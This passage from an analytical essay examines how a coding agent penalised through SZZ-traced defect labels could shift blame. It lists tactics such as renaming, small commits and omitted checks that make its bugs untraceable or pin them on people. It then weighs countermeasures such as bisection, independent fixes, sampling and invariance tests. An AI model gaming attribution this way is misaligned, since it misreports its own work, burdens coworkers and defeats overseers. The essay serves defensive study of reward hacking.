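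A defect-prediction model trained on SZZ labels could also score each of the eight attempts immediately. The coding agent would then learn to avoid predicted blame, and it could exploit the predictor's mistakes as well as SZZ's.

Noisy labels would slow training, but they don't favour writing fewer bugs over shifting the blame. In the numerical example, the tracing rule at first blames 5.8% of commits for bugs they contain. Halving either p or q lowers that share to 2.9%. Detecting the difference at 5% significance with 80% power takes about 770 commits at each rate, whichever factor was halved. The maker of a popular agent could collect that many quickly, though wrongly blamed commits would raise the number needed.

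Reviewers could remove the incentive to shift blame by rejecting enough of the commits that do it. In the same example, an edit that halves q raises the expected reward of a merged commit from 0.71 to about 0.86 points. Suppose reviewers would accept every commit without the edit, a rejected commit gets no reward, and the edit has no other downside. The edit then raises the agent's expected reward only if reviewers reject fewer than about 17% of the commits that contain it. If only one commit in a hundred contains a bug, that limit falls to about 1.5%.

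An agent that writes many bugs gains the most from shifting blame. Extra edits take computing time, and reviewers already complain that agents' pull requests are too large. Both problems would discourage sweeping renames and reformatting, but they would do little to discourage omitted checks or small commits, which add nothing for a reviewer to object to.

Writing better code also takes work, such as running more tests. Training would tend to lower whichever of p and q is easier to lower, and nobody has measured how hard each is for a coding agent to lower.

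### Whether anyone has tried it

As of early December 2026, no known public report describes a coding agent trained with a penalty based on SZZ labels, or an agent shifting blame in response to such a penalty. Companies do not publish all their reward rules, so some may use such a penalty privately.

The overview of rewards by task in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) also lists no reward based on defects later traced to a commit. The survey covers more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and sorts the rewards into five types: running the code, similarity to a reference answer, success in finding the right code, test coverage, and learned preferences.

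The closest public case is a model that Cognition and Applied Compute trained to find bugs in a code change, described in *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026). The known bugs for each commit came from later pull requests whose fixes "trace back to this commit". Applied Compute describes the data as a map from commits to the issues they introduced.

The training data therefore link commits to later bugs, as SZZ labels do, but the reward goes to a detector that examines the commits. The detector didn't write them and can't change who gets the blame, so it has no incentive to shift blame. Using the same kind of data to penalise a commit's author would create that incentive.

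Mistakes in tracing could still affect the detector. Its reward is its recall plus half its precision. For a commit with no recorded bugs, it earns the maximum of 1.5 if it reports nothing and zero if it reports a bug. If the tracing missed a bug caused by a forgotten check and the data listed that commit as clean, training would penalize the detector for finding a real bug. Feng and colleagues do not name their tracing method, so it is unclear how often this happened.

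## What makes defect attribution harder to shift?

The strongest safeguard against blame shifting would not depend on the edit history. Running the program comes closest, because renaming a variable or tangling a fix does not change the program's behaviour. Other safeguards change what gets blamed, who supplies the evidence, and how the company counts bugs it cannot trace.

### Running a test through the history

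Bisection, the search that `git bisect` automates, starts from an old version that passes a test and a recent one that fails it. It tests the version halfway between them and keeps the half that must contain the change from passing to failing.

Suppose 16 commits separate Ana's commit A from her fix. The agent's commit B is the fifth and Ben's rename, D, is the fourteenth. The test checks that the program adds the same fee to invoices 30 and 31 days late. It passes on A, because that version charges no late fees, and fails on the sixteenth commit.

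| Commit tested | Result | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | fails | 1 to 8 |
| 4 | passes | 5 to 8 |
| 6 | fails | 5 and 6 |
| 5 | fails | 5 |

Bisection correctly identifies B after four tests. A search through n commits takes about log₂ n tests, so even the GCC compiler's 221,779 commits would need only about 18. In *BISCEPTER*, Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026) found that half of the bugs in three large projects came from the newest 0.69% of commits. Concentrating the search there reduced the number of tests by about a quarter on average.

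The choice of test matters because a test that only checks for a fee at 30 days would also fail on A, which had no late fee yet. The search would then have no passing version to start from.

Ben's rename cannot change which commit bisection identifies, because the test fails both before and after the rename. Bisection also does not use the fix, so the result is the same whether Ana tangles the fix with other changes or only adds lines. It can also identify the right commit when the bug began in another file, as when Ben changed the fee in `settings.py` from dollars to cents.

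#### How often bisection works

Real projects are much harder to search than this example. *How Well Industry-Level Cause Bisection Works in Real-World* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares bisection results from Syzbot, Google's system for finding crashes in the Linux kernel, with the commits that developers had named for 1,070 bugs. Bisection found the right commit for 34% of the bugs, a wrong one for 41%, and none for the other 25%. It took about five hours per bug.

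Basic SZZ had a recall of 0.58 on the Linux fixes that Lyu and colleagues studied, but that figure is not directly comparable with results on Syzbot's bugs, which are all crashes and many of which depend on timing. *LLMBisect* (2025) uses a language model to compare candidate commits without running a test, and reports 91% accuracy on its own set of Linux bugs.

Some old versions do not build or start, so the search has to test neighbouring versions instead. Gu and colleagues found that the slower searches needed about 30 tests instead of the expected 14. In *Testing the past*, Maes-Bermejo, Gallego and Gortázar (2024) found a similar problem in 86 Java projects, where building old versions was the main obstacle to running their tests.

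Unstable tests caused half of the failures in Gu and colleagues' study. If a test exposes a bug in only one run out of eight, all ten runs on a faulty version miss it about 26% of the time. The search in the example tests three faulty versions, so it would reach B only about 40% of the time. A miss sends the search towards later commits, so an agent whose bugs rarely cause test failures would often escape blame.

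A further 30% of the failures occurred because Syzbot misidentified one crash as another. *syzbot bisection analysis* (2019) mentions a search that attributed a crash to a commit that changed only a comment. In *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories*, An, Choi and colleagues (2025) prevent such results by first discarding commits that don't change the code's syntax tree, which represents its structure. They keep refactorings in the search because detectors sometimes misclassify changes that alter behaviour as refactorings.

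A test can also stop working on older code. In *Meerkat*, Bursey, Sendner and colleagues describe a test that crashed Linux by making the 20th memory request fail. An unrelated change had removed an earlier request, so on versions before that change the test needed to target the 21st. The original test didn't trigger the crash on those versions, so bisection stopped at the unrelated change. By adapting tests to older versions, together with other improvements, they raised the success rate on 150 Linux bugs from 35% to 58%.

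#### Finding the trigger instead of the origin

According to *Syzbot 7 years of continuous kernel fuzzing* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2023), bisection finds the commit that exposed a bug, which may not be the commit at fault. In the earlier example of draft invoices without a due date, bisection would attribute the crash on Ana's older line to the agent's commit G.

Conversely, an agent could leave out a check that nothing needs yet, and bisection would attribute the resulting defect to whoever later made the check necessary. Where developers had named several commits as causes, Gu and colleagues treated the latest as correct, so their accuracy figure does not count such an attribution as an error.

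Several of Bursey and colleagues' bisection searches ended at the commit that added the assertion that detected the bug. An assertion is a check that reports an error when the program enters a state that should be impossible. Penalising an agent for the commits that bisection identifies could therefore discourage it from adding assertions, which help developers find bugs.

### Blaming the pull request

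Under L-SZZ, an agent can avoid blame by dividing its work into smaller commits. Blaming pull requests instead of commits prevents this, because a pull request's size does not depend on how many commits it contains.

Mozilla's developers already record blame this way for Firefox, and *RippleGUItester* (2026) found that 11,910 of 97,347 pull requests (12.2%) had introduced at least one bug. The true share is probably higher, because users never notice some bugs and developers do not link others to their cause.

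The agent could still lower its count of buggy pull requests by combining its work into fewer of them. Suppose it makes 100 changes, each with a 10% chance of containing a bug. If it submits them separately, about ten pull requests will contain a bug on average. If it combines them into ten pull requests of ten changes each, only about 6.5 will contain at least one bug. Counting bugs instead of buggy pull requests removes this advantage.

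Pull requests also make it harder to blame one author, because an agent and a person may both have contributed. The company would need a rule for dividing the penalty and would have to require a pull request for every change. Even then, if Ben edits the agent's faulty line in a later pull request, line blame leads to his pull request rather than the one that introduced the fault.

### Keeping the agent away from the evidence

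A company can keep an agent from writing the fixes that decide its score by assigning those fixes to a person, or to another agent whose reward does not depend on the defect count. A second copy of the same model is not independent if the company trains both copies on a shared score.

This could be demanding in projects where agents do much of the repair work. A less demanding option is to let the agent write the fix after somebody else has confirmed the bug, written a test that exposes it and recorded the link to the bug report. The trace can then start from the test, whatever form the fix takes. No published study appears to have tested this option.

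The company can also leave commit messages out of the input to the method that assigns blame, since Claude Code was almost as accurate without them in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*. This would stop misleading messages from shifting the blame, but it would also remove honest messages, which sometimes contain the best clue. In one of *LLMBisect*'s examples, a Linux fix added a check to one function, but the bug came from a change to another, and the fix's message mentioned that other function.

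Whoever labels the bugs also needs some independence from the automated method. Bursey and colleagues checked developers' labels for 200 Linux bugs and found that 13 were wrong and that Syzbot's bisection had often misled developers into naming the commit that added an assertion. People who check an attribution should reach their own answer before they see the automated one.

### Counting bugs that cannot be traced

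If a company drops every bug that its method cannot trace, an agent gains whenever its bugs become harder to trace. The company could instead divide responsibility for each untraced bug among everyone who wrote the affected code, in proportion to how much they wrote. This proposal also has no published test.

Suppose that an agent and a group of people each write half of a program and each introduce 100 bugs. At first, 17 bugs on each side are untraceable, and the method attributes all the others correctly. The agent then changes its style so that 35 of its 100 bugs are untraceable:

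| Agent's untraceable bugs | Bugs charged to the agent if the company drops them | Bugs charged to the agent if the company divides them |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 83 | 100 |
| 35 | 65 | 91 |

Dividing the untraced bugs halves the agent's gain, from 18 bugs to 9, but nine bugs that the agent wrote are now counted against the people. In general, if the agent wrote a share s of the code and the penalty for each bug is λ points, making one more bug untraceable reduces the agent's penalty by λ when the company drops such bugs and by λ × (1 − s) when it divides them. Dividing them therefore works best when the agent wrote most of the code.

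This rule also counts extrinsic bugs, which no commit introduced, against authors. Investigating each untraced bug would be fairer but take more work. At a minimum, the company can publish the share of untraced bugs beside the defect count, so that a sudden rise in that share is visible.

Evaluations of bisection also need to count the bugs for which it gives no answer. It gave none for 55% of the bugs that Gu and colleagues studied in the newest group of kernel versions. Bursey and colleagues left out 50 bugs that none of their tools could reproduce. Their method succeeded on 58% of the remaining 150, which would be about 44% of all 200 if the excluded bugs counted as failures.

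### Comparing methods and checking a sample

An edit that causes one attribution method to blame the wrong commit may not affect another, so disagreement between methods can show which cases to check. But the methods have to use different kinds of evidence. Basic SZZ, R-SZZ and L-SZZ, for example, all fail on fixes that only add code. Pairing bisection with line blame would be more informative.

Adding more methods based on language models may not help much either. On the 67 fixes with corrected labels in *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies*, Claude Code found the right commit for 65 in at least one of three runs. Four other methods that use language models found the right commit for only one of the two it missed.

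Agreement between runs does not guarantee a correct answer either. Claude Code's three runs agreed on 68 of the original 79 fixes, but 11 of those answers differed from the developers' labels. Some of those labels were wrong.

People therefore need to check a random sample of all fixed bugs. If they checked only bugs blamed on the agent, they would never see the ones it had shifted to Ben or made untraceable. If a check of 200 bugs found that the method had wrongly cleared the agent in 20, the true rate would probably be between 7% and 15%.

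Such checks take time. Bursey and colleagues spent 300 person-hours analysing the results for their 150 bugs, or about two hours per bug. At that pace, checking 200 bugs would take 400 person-hours, though their bugs came from the Linux kernel, where bugs are unusually difficult.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar review of the tests that decide coding agents' rewards. Language models had flagged individual checks within those tests as likely to reject correct fixes. Two people who did not know the models' verdicts judged a sample, and both agreed with 33 of the 45 flags. They also judged 30 unflagged checks, in which one person found three problems and the other found one. A sample of attributions should likewise include bugs that the method attributed to nobody.

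### Testing whether harmless edits move the blame

A company could measure how easily blame shifts before it relies on an attribution method. The following invariance test is a proposal:

1. Collect bug fixes whose guilty commits are known.
2. Rewrite each history in ways that preserve the program's behaviour, such as renaming a variable, squashing commits or adding an unrelated rename to the fix.
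3. Run tests on the old and new versions to confirm that the behaviour is the same.
4. Run the attribution method on both histories and compare the commits it blames.

The test also needs a record of which rewritten commit corresponds to each original one.

Two scores are useful: how often the blame changes at all, and how often the method stops blaming the guilty commit. For the late-fee bug, every method in this table blames B before the rewrite:

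| Rewrite | Basic SZZ | R-SZZ | L-SZZ | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben renames `days_late` after B | D | D | D | B |
| The fix also renames `invoice` | A, B, C | C | A | B |
| The fix only adds a line | nobody | nobody | nobody | B |
| The agent squashes B with its next commit | B | B | B | B |
| Ben renames the function that the test calls | B | B | B | no single commit |
| **Blame changes** | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
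| **Agent escapes blame** | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Basic SZZ has a lower escape score than R-SZZ and L-SZZ because it still blames the agent, along with two innocent commits, when the fix renames `invoice`. Bisection fails on the last rewrite because the test calls a function by a name that does not exist in older versions. These scores depend on the choice of rewrites, so they do not predict how often an agent would escape blame in practice.

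A method needs good accuracy as well as a good score. Many of these rewrites would not affect a rule that always blames the second commit. In the test by Higo and colleagues, that rule was correct for 160 of 279 artificial histories and the SZZ tool PyDriller for 161, but both were correct on only 97 of the same histories.

Some methods give different answers for the same history, as Claude Code sometimes did between runs. Higo and colleagues found that the number of histories L-SZZ traced correctly varied from 152 to 155, depending on a random setting in Python. Running each method several times on the original history would show how much of the shift in attribution comes from this variation.

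No test of this kind on real histories appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Higo and colleagues' benchmark is the closest, since its artificial histories include refactorings, tangled fixes and rebases. However, it scores each history against a known answer instead of comparing the same history before and after a rewrite. Higo and colleagues suggest adding histories based on real fixes.

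*Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* tested one such change on real projects by removing commit messages. It compared overall accuracy, which can hide changes in individual answers. In Higo and colleagues' benchmark, for example, moving from lines to tokens made basic SZZ trace 31 more histories correctly but get 23 others wrong that it had previously traced correctly, a net gain of only eight.

### Monitoring agents without training them on blame

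A company could use attribution to monitor its agents but not to reward them, so that training no longer directly favours edits that move blame. Cursor discovered its model's exploits through monitoring, which is easier when the monitored measure is not also the reward.

The company may still select agents that shift blame if it always releases the version with the fewest blamed defects, or keeps adjusting its training until the count falls. This pressure is weaker than it would be within training, because the company compares a few versions, whereas training compares many individual attempts.

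The main drawback is that the agent no longer learns directly from bugs that appear after its code is merged. The company could recover some of that information by turning each confirmed bug into a training task. For the late-fee bug, the agent would have to write the feature again and pass a test for invoices exactly 30 days late. The reward would depend on what the program did, so changing the commit history would not help the agent.

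Rewards based on tests also have errors. Zhang and colleagues judged the tests for 2,001 tasks and found that 55% of the tasks had a test that rejected correct fixes. In a set of tasks that had passed the audit, at least 26.1% of the distinct solutions that passed the tests were wrong. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. Researchers can find such errors by running the code, without waiting months for a user to report a bug.

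Attribution seems better used for monitoring than for training until a method has done well on an invariance test. If a company trains on blamed defects, it should keep at least one measure out of the reward. One option is to assign projects randomly to the old or new version of the agent and count every bug in each group, whoever gets the blame. If blamed defects fall but the total does not, the agent may be shifting blame. This comparison would be slow and would include people's bugs, but moving blame from one author to another would not change the total.
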